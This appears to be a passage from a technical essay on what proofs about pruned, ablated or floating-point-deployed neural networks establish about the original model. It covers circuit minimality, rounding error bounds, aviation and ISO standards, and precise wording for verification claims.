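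Without monotonicity, the limit can be wrong. In the XOR network, deleting any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network. The method would therefore treat each as a blocking set and conclude that a circuit needs all five, although {v₁} is enough.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on 50 images with a digit classifier of about 30 neurons. They tried deleting every group of one, two or three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. No greedy circuit was smaller than its lower limit, and some matched it, which proves that those circuits are cardinally minimal if the test is monotonic. Some of the smallest hitting sets also passed the test. Binary search was the fastest method but found larger circuits, and the hitting-set method was the slowest.

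For one image, the search returned an empty circuit, and Hadad and colleagues excluded this case. An empty circuit can pass because the neurons outside the circuit still carry information. In this experiment, their values came from images whose pixels differed from those of the test image by at most 0.012, so together they could produce nearly the right scores.

The same effect may explain why the earlier circuits averaged only 11 neurons when the missing neurons' values were taken from very similar images. A small circuit can pass such a test mainly because the rest of the network still supplies most of the answer.

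### Where edge necessity fits

Somani proved that each edge in the quotation-mark circuit is necessary, meaning that deleting it changes the decision on at least one listed prompt. To place this result on the scale, we use agreement with the reference program P on every prompt in the declared domain D as the test.

Somani's circuit passes this test. Suppose that deleting an edge e changes the circuit's decision on some prompt x. The original decision was P(x), so the new decision differs from P(x) and the smaller circuit fails.

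If instead the circuit fails without e, then the circuit without e disagrees with P(x) on some prompt x. The full circuit agreed with P(x) on that prompt, so deleting e changed the decision. Therefore, for a circuit that agrees with P on all of D, edge necessity is the same as local minimality for this test, with edges as the parts and zero as the replacement value.

This works only if the agreement is complete. If a circuit gets one prompt wrong and deleting an edge corrects the error, the edge counts as necessary because deleting it changed a decision, even though the circuit is better without it.

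Somani's circuit also meets the next grade, subset-minimality, because its edges form a single chain and deleting one or more of them breaks it. This argument doesn't apply to a circuit with several routes, where two edges might cancel, as v₂ and v₃ do.

Proving that the chain is cardinally minimal would require ruling out every circuit in the graph with one or two edges. In such a circuit, information from the embedding can reach the scores only directly or through a single attention head or MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so there are only a few hundred circuits to test. Somani does not claim cardinal minimality and notes that edge necessity "is not global circuit minimality".

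Even if no smaller circuit passed, the result would hold only for that graph. A graph of individual neurons might show that most of the MLP layer is unnecessary. Someone could also build another modified model whose program head reads the embeddings with no MLP layer in between.

### Does the original model need the circuit?

Edge necessity doesn't establish that the original model needs any of these edges, because extraction removes the model's backup route before the test.

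Adolfi and colleagues use a much stronger definition of necessity. They call a set of components necessary if it overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour, which makes it a blocking set. In the XOR network, no single component is necessary in this sense, because {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both sufficient and share no components. The smallest necessary sets, such as {v₁, v₂, v₃}, have three components.

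Somani's program head is necessary in this sense only if every circuit without it gets at least one of the 1,280 prompts wrong. The ablation results don't establish this even for the calibrated model. That model gets 24 prompts wrong without its two program heads, but deleting more components might correct those answers, since zero ablation isn't monotonic.

Because of the 24 errors, the full calibrated model without the two heads fails if it must answer every prompt correctly, but passes if 98% accuracy is enough.

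### Several circuits for one behaviour

The XOR network has 64 possible circuits, counting the empty one. Sixteen of them output x₂ on every input, and five of those are subset-minimal: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. The first reads x₂ directly, while the other four combine x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂ so that x₁ cancels.

{v₁} is the only cardinally minimal set, but its smaller size doesn't make it a better description of the network. The full network sums all six components, and the test doesn't show that v₁ is the actual mechanism and the others are only backups.

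The same ambiguity appears in language models. Makou and colleagues' repeated searches for a circuit, described earlier, also returned different sets of edges.

Simas proves that if every combination of input values is tested, a system has exactly one smallest set of inputs that preserves every decision. If some combinations never occur, there may be several such sets. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading and the right action depends on that reading, either sensor alone is enough.

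Testing every possible input doesn't guarantee a unique minimal circuit. The XOR test covers all inputs and still leaves five subset-minimal circuits. Full coverage determines what the network computes, but several of its parts may be able to compute it.

One circuit is enough to show that certain parts of a network can do a task. Explaining how the original network does it also requires evidence that rules out the other circuits, and removing a behaviour requires disabling every circuit that could produce it.

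### How hard minimal circuits are to find

Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard these searches are in MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate part. Deciding whether some circuit within a given size limit reproduces the network's output on a given input is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one may be much harder.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. Checking a proposed circuit is no longer easy, because it requires ruling out a mismatch on every input.

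The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Even counting the circuits that work is hard, so a researcher who has found one may have no practical way to learn how many others exist.

Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception, because binary search quickly finds one for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed results of ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's components one at a time and deletes those whose removal has little effect on behaviour. ACDC runs too quickly to be likely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can contain many superfluous parts, which may be why such methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary.

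Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size. If the test is monotonic, greedy search needs only one check per part, but each check may be slow. In the related problem of removing inputs, Simas proves that checking a single deletion can be coNP-complete, even when the system has only two possible actions.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Somani's edge-necessity check avoids the difficulty because it involves only three deletions and a fixed list of prompts.

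### The smallest repair

In work on repairing networks, "minimal" usually refers to the size of a change in the weights, not the number of parts in a circuit. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, start with a network that misclassifies a known, finite set of inputs S. If θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the change, the problem is to

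minimize ‖δ‖ such that the network with weights θ + δ classifies every x in S correctly

Keeping δ small is meant to preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs. Earlier methods changed the weights of only one layer. Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network into sections and proposes new values for the layers where the sections meet. It then uses a verifier to look for a small weight change in each section that produces those values, and keeps the best overall repair it finds before time runs out.

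In Refaeli and Katz's example, a network gives two classes scores of 11 and −11, but the second class should win by at least 0.1. The smallest repair to a single layer changes one weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. A repair to two layers changes one weight from 0.01 to 0 and another from −1 to 1.1, for a total change of 2.11, and the scores become 1 and 1.1. Refaeli and Katz point out that splitting the network differently, or choosing different values where the sections meet, might give a smaller repair, so this one may not be minimal overall.

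The same example shows that a small weight change can cause a large change in behaviour. Changing the first weight by 0.01 lowers the first class's score from 11 to 1, because the next layer multiplies the difference by 1,000. The size of δ is therefore not a residual bound, so a guarantee about the original network doesn't carry over just because the repair is small.

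## Exact arithmetic and the arithmetic of the deployed model

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer running it rounds after almost every operation. The deployed model is therefore a modified version of the network in the proof, even if nobody has pruned, quantized or retrained it. A guarantee carries over to the deployed model only with a transfer condition that accounts for the rounding.

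Computers usually store a network's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and a separate exponent. Float64 (double precision) keeps 53 digits and float32 keeps 24. Float64 can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ → 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 → 0 + 1 = 1

In the upper calculation, the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and loses the 1. With real numbers, both calculations give 1.

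Every neuron computes a sum, often of hundreds or thousands of terms, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits that sum among many threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the GPU is processing. It cites measurements on a language model with 7 billion parameters, running in a 16-bit format, whose accuracy moved by up to nine percentage points when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation changed. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA documentation that does not specify the order of addition or the rounding in NVIDIA's matrix units.

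### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if everything it proves is true of the real-number network, and *practically sound* if everything it proves is true of the deployed network. When the order of addition can vary, the deployed network can have several possible outputs for one input, and practical soundness requires a proved property to hold for all of them.

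Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so the computed range always contains the exact value. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, recheck most of their certificates this way, but note that "sound" refers to the real-number network, not a deployed float32 one. A proof in exact fractions, like Somani's, avoids rounding errors in the verifier but does not account for those in the deployed network.

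Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one order can miss outputs produced in another. In the sum above, for example, a verifier that subtracts before adding the 1 never rounds, so its range contains only the exact value, 1. A program that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier also adds the 1 first, it bounds 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and its final range of 0 to 2 contains both 0 and 1.

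A verifier could cover every order of addition by finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

They also tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, each with a planted behaviour that appears only under certain arithmetic conditions. With its weights unchanged, a network could be 98.11% accurate in one computing environment and 0.11% accurate in another. For one network on a GPU, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 switched between the two.

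All ten configurations missed the behaviour that depended on numerical precision and one that depended on a rare order of addition. Six also missed a behaviour that depended on more common orders. All ten detected the easiest behaviour, which interval bounds cover if the verifier adds in the usual order.

The rare-order behaviour never appeared in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so someone who uses only those environments could argue that missing it does no harm. The researchers reply that it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex system might use. The precision failure is harder to dismiss because developers often check a model in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit.

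### Ordinary networks and altered ones

These networks were built to mislead verifiers, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for certificates that rounding makes false in three ordinary image classifiers. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. A certificate is false if the float32 network classifies some image within the certified distance differently from the original image.

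Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the distances that researchers normally certify, a search found no false certificates for any test image.

Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false at the normal distance. For a classifier of colour photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. These are minimum counts because the search could have missed others.

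Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a certificate for an ordinary float32 network with comfortable margins. An auditor can't assume this when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

### Following the deployed arithmetic exactly

A verifier can avoid the problem by using the same order of operations and precision as the deployed program. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way are practically sound if the program always uses the same order. It is difficult to find out what that order is and keep it fixed.

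Yang and colleagues worked out the order of operations used by cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for multiplying matrices. They wrote replacement routines that matched its results bit for bit in every test on three types of GPU, apart from cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also built a checker that can prove two compiled GPU programs always give identical bits. The checker is sound, but it sometimes fails to recognize that two programs agree.

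Fixing the order of operations can slow a model down. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. After they changed a GPU compiler, 19 of 27 routines for sums and similar operations ran within 10% of their unrestricted speed. They also report that the software used to train the large language model DeepSeek-V4 produces the same bits for an input regardless of what else is in the batch.

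A proof about the deployed model also requires knowing how the hardware rounds. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) provides software models of the matrix units in four data-centre GPUs. These units don't follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. The researchers refined each software model until it matched the hardware bit for bit on a large set of random inputs. This is strong evidence that the software models are accurate, but not a proof, and a mismatch on an untested input could invalidate a guarantee that relies on them.

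A perfect description of the arithmetic defines the function that the deployed network computes, but proving something about that function is a separate problem. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) define a network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can then interpret it over real numbers, intervals or float32. They prove that, as long as no number overflows or becomes invalid, their bit-level version of float32 matches a simpler model in which each operation computes the exact result and then rounds it.

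The bit-level version is very slow. In one comparison, a small search for failures in a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds in bit-level float32, roughly 80,000 times as long. George and colleagues also leave GPU code outside the proof. Users can test whether the GPU code agrees with the Lean definition, but a guarantee about that code still depends on assuming that it does.

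### Fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed-point format stores each number as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/256, so adding numbers in any order gives the same total as long as nothing overflows. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification.

Fixed-point arithmetic is also simpler to analyze than floating-point arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that each digit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the matching digits of the two numbers and a carry. Floating-point addition has to align the two numbers first, because their exponents can differ. The simplicity of fixed-point addition helps with proofs about how much memory verification needs, but it doesn't provide a fast verifier.

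*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that runs whole models in integer arithmetic. For each part of a model, an automatic check runs the integer version and a floating-point reference on a fixed test input. It confirms that the integer output is identical when the run is repeated, records a hash of that output, and measures how far the output is from the reference. Some operations match the reference exactly, but matrix products generally match it only approximately.

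Anyone can reproduce the integer model's output, but its closeness to the floating-point model has only been measured on test inputs. Converting an existing network to integers is a form of quantization, so extending a proof about the integer model to the floating-point model still requires a residual bound.

### Verifying the program's code

Source code specifies the order of operations, so general software verifiers can in principle check the program itself. This could be useful for activation functions such as SoftSign, which computes x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in float32, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that relies on SoftSign never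 decreasing may therefore fail for the code.

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most of the verifiers had improved sharply after an earlier version of the benchmark was released, but they are still far from handling a language model.

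Some of the C programs came from benchmarks for ordinary network verifiers. In 2 of the 208 cases where those verifiers had found a violation, none of their counterexamples reproduced it in the C program. Rounding can therefore invalidate a counterexample as well as a proof.

The original benchmarks use ONNX, a common file format for neural networks that doesn't fix the order of arithmetic operations. Each C program is therefore only one possible implementation of its network, and a proof about the program doesn't cover a GPU version that adds numbers in a different order.

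### Rounding as a residual bound

Another approach is to prove a limit on how much rounding can change the network's output and require a margin larger than that limit. The limit is a residual bound between the real-number network and the deployed one, so the margin test used for pruned networks also applies.

Murray starts from a standard result about a sum of n products, w₁z₁ to wₙzₙ:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|w₁z₁| + |w₂z₂| + … + |wₙzₙ|), where γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

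Here u is the largest relative error from a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for float32. Numbers extremely close to zero need a further allowance, which is usually negligible. The limit holds for every order of addition, so it can be used without knowing which order the hardware uses.

Suppose each score is the sum of 768 products whose absolute values add up to at most 50, and that rounding happens only in this last step. In float32, γ is about 0.000046, so rounding changes each score by at most 50γ, or about 0.0023, and the margin by at most 0.0046. If a verifier proves that the real-number margin is at least 0.01 throughout the declared domain, the float32 network gives the same answer as the real-number network on every input in that domain that float32 can represent. A proven margin of only 0.003 doesn't settle whether the answers agree. In float16, which has 11 significant bits, γ is about 0.455,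 and the bound on each score's error is almost 23, which is too large to be useful.

In a deeper network, each layer can magnify the errors from earlier layers and add new ones. Murray bounds this growth layer by layer and certifies an input x if, for every competing answer,

observed margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

The radius ε is the largest change to the input that the certificate covers, and L limits how fast the real-number margin can fall as the input changes. E₁ accounts for rounding in the run on x that produced the observed margin, and E₂ accounts for rounding on any other input within the radius.

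| Test images | Certified if rounding is ignored | Certified with a rounding allowance | Certified with a tighter, measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The tighter allowance uses a float64 run of the same network. Murray measures how far the float32 run is from the float64 run, then adds a proved limit on the float64 run's error, so the result is still a guarantee. CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the changes being certified, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input.

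The method takes milliseconds per image, and it rejected every false certificate that Murray found, including those for the altered networks. It certified nothing in float16. The theory covers fully connected networks whose activation functions don't round, under standard floating-point rules. It does not yet cover specialized GPU routines.

Provable limits on rounding error can be much larger than the actual errors. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for individual operations in several models, including Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. In transformers, the measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the provable limits.

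The aim was to check whether a cloud provider had run the agreed model. Attacks designed to stay within the provable limits succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, while none got past thresholds based on the measured differences. Measured thresholds are therefore better for catching this kind of tampering, but they can't extend a guarantee to the deployed model because they don't bound the error on every input.

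### Rounding in the GPT-2-scale case

Rounding can complicate even a simple comparison, as Somani's records show. In exact arithmetic, folding the fixed divisions that replaced LayerNorm into the next layers' weights does not change the network's outputs, but the first comparison showed a large discrepancy.

The cause was bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant bits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart, so a tiny difference before rounding can change a score by about 0.06. When Somani repeated the folding in float64 and compared the networks in float32, the largest difference in any score was 6.58 × 10⁻⁵, and both networks always gave the same top token in the test. The folding was therefore correct, but the two versions would still give different scores in bfloat16.

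Rounding affects the ablation identity less, because the two ablated networks perform identical operations and so round the same way if those operations run in the same order on the same hardware. Somani reports that the two networks' decisions and margins matched exactly.

Somani compared the proof's exact encoding of the final three-edge circuit with the same circuit running in PyTorch. The largest difference in either quotation mark's score was 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. If that were a proved limit for every listed prompt, rounding could change a decision only where the margin was at most 2.22 × 10⁻⁸.

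The certified radii make such a small margin very unlikely. The smallest radius is 0.01515, so a margin that small would require the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights to add up to less than 0.0000015, making the weights almost identical.

However, Somani lists the encoding error as a measurement and acknowledges that the float32 checks "do not prove bit-for-bit equivalence to every hardware floating-point path". A company could verify the 1,280 decisions in the deployed arithmetic by running the deployed circuit on every prompt, as long as the hardware and the order of addition stay the same. The robustness result would need a proved rounding bound. Murray's theorem doesn't cover the whole circuit as it stands, because LeakyReLU generally rounds when it multiplies a negative number by a constant, but Murray expects such activations to add only one more term to the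 bound.

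## How to state a claim about a modified network

The phrase "verified model" leaves out most of what a proof depends on. A complete claim about a modified network includes seven things, and readers may misunderstand the claim if any of them is missing. The middle column of the table describes Somani's quotation-mark circuit.

| What the claim names | In Somani's result | False reading if it is missing |
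|---|---|---|
| The exact network, with hashes of its weights | A three-edge circuit from the calibrated model | The proof covers any model with the same name |
| The arithmetic | Exact fractions | The program gives the same answers on any chip |
| The declared domain | 1,280 listed prompts | The circuit works on every prompt |
| The outputs considered | The scores of two quotation marks | The network's next token is the right mark |
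| The property, with its quantifiers | For each edge, some prompt on which deleting it changes the choice | Every edge matters on every prompt |
| The ablation | Missing parts contribute zero | The circuit behaves the same way inside the full model |
| The relation to the original | Equal outputs once both program heads are ablated, and nothing proved with them intact | The original has the property too |

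Hashes identify the weights but not necessarily the whole network. The same weights compute a different function if someone changes the rule in a program head or the constant that LeakyReLU applies to negative numbers. A complete record therefore also specifies the architecture and any rules stored outside the weights. Different hashes don't prove that two networks differ, because saving the same weights in another file format usually changes the file's hash.

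Naming a number format such as float32 only partly specifies the arithmetic. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail. The lowest gives only the mathematical formulas. The next adds the number formats and what happens when a result is too large for its format. The third fixes the order of every operation and how the program approximates functions such as exponentials. The highest also fixes which hardware units perform the operations and when they round.

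At the highest level of match that Valot and colleagues define, the trained and deployed models give identical bits on the samples in a dataset. Even a "bit-accurate" copy may therefore differ from the trained model on other inputs.

A claim can mention its domain and still mislead. Xie and Alanwar study models such as Mamba, which process text of any length with a fixed-size memory. One of their certificates covers a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if an attacker alters each copy slightly. A tighter certificate covers only the limit as the number of copies goes to infinity. Both could be described as "certified for infinite contexts", but the tighter one doesn't cover any finite text, which is all a user could enter.

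A claim that an edge is necessary needs to say whether it holds for some prompts or all of them. Deleting any one edge in Somani's circuit changes the result on 640 prompts and changes nothing on the other 640. A robustness claim also needs to say where the perturbation enters. Otherwise, readers could take "robust at 0.01" to refer to changes to the prompt, when Somani's result concerns shifts in the final state.

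### Proved, measured and not claimed

Somani's three lists (proved, measured and not claimed) are useful because proofs and measurements often appear side by side. One of Somani's tables puts both the certified radii and the perplexity in a column headed "Verified or measured result", so a reader who copied a number from it could easily mistake a measured result for a proved one, or the reverse.

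The third list can't include everything that remains unproved, so it should name the false conclusions that readers are most likely to draw.

Xie and Alanwar define the real-number network that their certificates cover, down to the code's stored constants, an archived table of word vectors and a particular library's version of one function. They also list the certificates they did not recheck for rounding. They say the recheck relies on one assumption about the math library, and they tested that assumption by measurement.

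They also separate patterns in their data from theorems. For small perturbations and at the text lengths they measured, the bounds in their two-layer models did not get looser as the text got longer, but they point out that no theorem predicts this.

The assumption about the math library doesn't fit neatly into Somani's lists. The certificates are proved if the assumption holds, but the evidence for the assumption is a measurement. A fourth list, for assumptions, would make this clear. It could also include the software a proof relies on, such as the solver and the code that translates the network into equations.

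A conclusion that combines several statements is only as strong as the weakest of them. Somani's proof covers the exact circuit, and only a measurement connects that circuit to the one running in PyTorch. The claim that the PyTorch circuit always chooses the right mark therefore belongs in the list of measured claims.

Failed searches also need careful wording. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that "we identified no" means only that something was absent from their collection of 121 works at a stated date. An engineer whose attack finds no counterexample should likewise write "we found none" rather than "there are none".

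Kekatos and colleagues also argue that a verdict should come with a *warrant*. This is a separate statement of what someone has guaranteed and on what grounds, and others can check it. For a modified network, the seven items and the four lists would make a good warrant.

### Four corrected claims

| Faulty claim | Corrected claim |
|---|---|
| "The model provably closes quotes" | On each of 1,280 listed prompts, the three-edge circuit scores the right closing mark above the other one. This holds in exact fractions, with all other contributions set to zero. The proof does not cover the full calibrated model or the original. |
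| "The pruned network is equivalent" | In real-number arithmetic, the pruned network chooses the same class as the original on every input in D where the original is at least 90% confident. |
| "The circuit is minimal" | Setting any one or more of the circuit's three edges to zero makes it wrong on at least one of the 1,280 prompts. A different circuit with fewer edges might also work. |
| "The classifier is certified robust" | With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every image within a distance of 0.64 from this one. The certificate does not cover the base classifier. |

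In the first case, a writer can add that the full calibrated model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts when Somani ran it. This result is a measurement, so it needs a separate sentence.

The second correction assumes that someone has proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence. A writer who calls a network "equivalent" also has to name the network it was compared with. If an engineer prunes a network and then retrains it, there are three networks, and a proof that compares the pruned and retrained versions doesn't involve the original. The writer also has to state which network's confidence the 0.9 refers to, since the pruned network may be unsure where the original is confident.

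The third correction holds only for a graph that treats each MLP layer as one part, and only for the circuit, not the original.

The fourth uses the earlier smoothing example, with a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The certificate applies to one image, so a claim about the whole classifier should give the share of test images certified and the distance the certificates cover. It should also give the share on which the certified answer was right, because a certificate can hold for a wrong answer.

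### What the standards cover

Aviation guidance covers modified models because the version that flies is rarely identical to the trained one. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets out its guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Under this guidance, a company should identify every change it makes after training, such as converting the model to another format or choosing fixed-point arithmetic, and check how the change affects the model's behaviour. It should also list the properties it expects to preserve and verify that no change has "adversely altered" them. EASA expects this to require specific techniques, such as formal methods, and stated tolerances.

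If an optimization affects behaviour, as pruning usually does, EASA requires it to be done in the training stage so that verification there covers it. A company that moves an approved model to new hardware can keep most of its evidence about training but has to meet the implementation objectives again.

These objectives all concern what carries over from the trained model to the implemented one. They don't address what a proof about the implemented model establishes about the trained one, which makes sense because the agency approves what is installed on aircraft, and that is the implemented model. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by August 12, 2026.

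Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a more detailed standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

The draft's main aim for implementation is "semantics preservation" of the trained model on its final hardware, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023). Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, note that the draft leaves room for interpretation and covers only the less critical kinds of failure. They propose a precise condition. Let f be the true function, f₁ the trained model, f₂ the implemented model and M a measure of error with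 an acceptable limit R. The company finds a tolerance ε and a safety budget b such that

if |M(f, f₁)| ≤ R − b and f₁ and f₂ never differ by more than ε, then |M(f, f₂)| ≤ R

Suppose M is the largest error, the limit is 10, and the trained model's largest error is 7. The implemented model then stays within the limit if its output never differs from the trained model's by more than 3.

This is a transfer condition, but it covers only the test dataset. A proof about every input in a ball would carry over to the original model only if the difference between the two networks were bounded throughout the ball.

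The budget also has to be right for each measure, and the paper's formula for mean squared error can give a budget that is too small. The formula is ε² + 2ε|bias|, where the bias is the trained model's average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling. Suppose the right answer is 0 for two samples, the trained model outputs 1 and −1, and the implemented model outputs 1.1 and −1.1. The bias is 0 and ε is 0.1, so the budget is 0.01, but the mean squared error rises by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21. Replacing |bias| with the average absolute error, which is 1 here, gives a budget of 0.21. With this change, the condition holds in every case.

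Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a general standard for proving robustness. It requires clearly defined attributes for every domain, such as a maximum sentence length. ISO/IEC also warn that a guarantee about changes to one sample doesn't extend to other samples, and they allow for an inconclusive result as well as a proof or a counterexample.

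The standard describes formal analysis as starting from a model that precisely captures all of a system's possible behaviours. A pruned network is generally not such a model of the original network. The standard's list of definitions has no term for a modified network or for a relation between two networks. The standard has separate clauses on deployment and on changes in robustness during operation.

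ISO/IEC define a domain as "bounded" if it contains a finite number of objects. By that definition, a small ball of images with real-valued pixels is unbounded, although mathematicians would call it bounded. Writing "1,280 listed prompts" or "every image within 0.01 of this one" avoids the ambiguity.

Researchers can write the property in VNN-LIB, a format for verification questions that many tools can read. Version 2.0 allows questions about several networks and about hidden layers (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). Researchers can therefore ask for an input on which the original and the pruned network choose different classes, or for a shift in a hidden layer that changes an answer. If a sound verifier shows that no such input exists, they have a transfer condition.

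The new version also lets users state number types and defines what floating-point queries mean at various precisions. But networks are usually in ONNX format, which has no formal semantics, so a complete claim still has to include how the verifier interpreted the network file.

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural network verification tools. When one of its benchmarks uses a simplified replacement for another network, an answer earns the same points whether or not it is also true of the original.

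### A one-sentence form

An obvious objection is that nobody will put seven items and four lists in a release note. That is fair, and most of the detail can go in a linked record. The sentence that people will actually read needs to keep the property, the modified model, the domain and whether the proof reaches the original:

"We proved [property] for [modified model] on [domain], but not for [original]."

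An engineer who has pruned an image classifier could replace "the model is verified" with "We proved that the pruned network keeps its answer on 1,000 test images when each pixel changes by up to one brightness level. We have not proved this for the original network." If a second proof relating the two networks extends the guarantee to the original on some inputs, the engineer can replace the last sentence with a description of those inputs.

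The hashes and the ablation can usually stay in the record. The claim itself should specify the arithmetic if the deployed model uses very few bits or the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat, because rounding is then much more likely to make the claim false.

Naming the modified model at the start of the sentence also helps, because people who repeat a claim often drop the ending. "The pruned network is robust on these 1,000 images, but we haven't checked the original" is still true if someone cuts everything after the comma. The same cut to "The model is robust, although we checked only a pruned version" leaves a claim about the original that nobody has checked.
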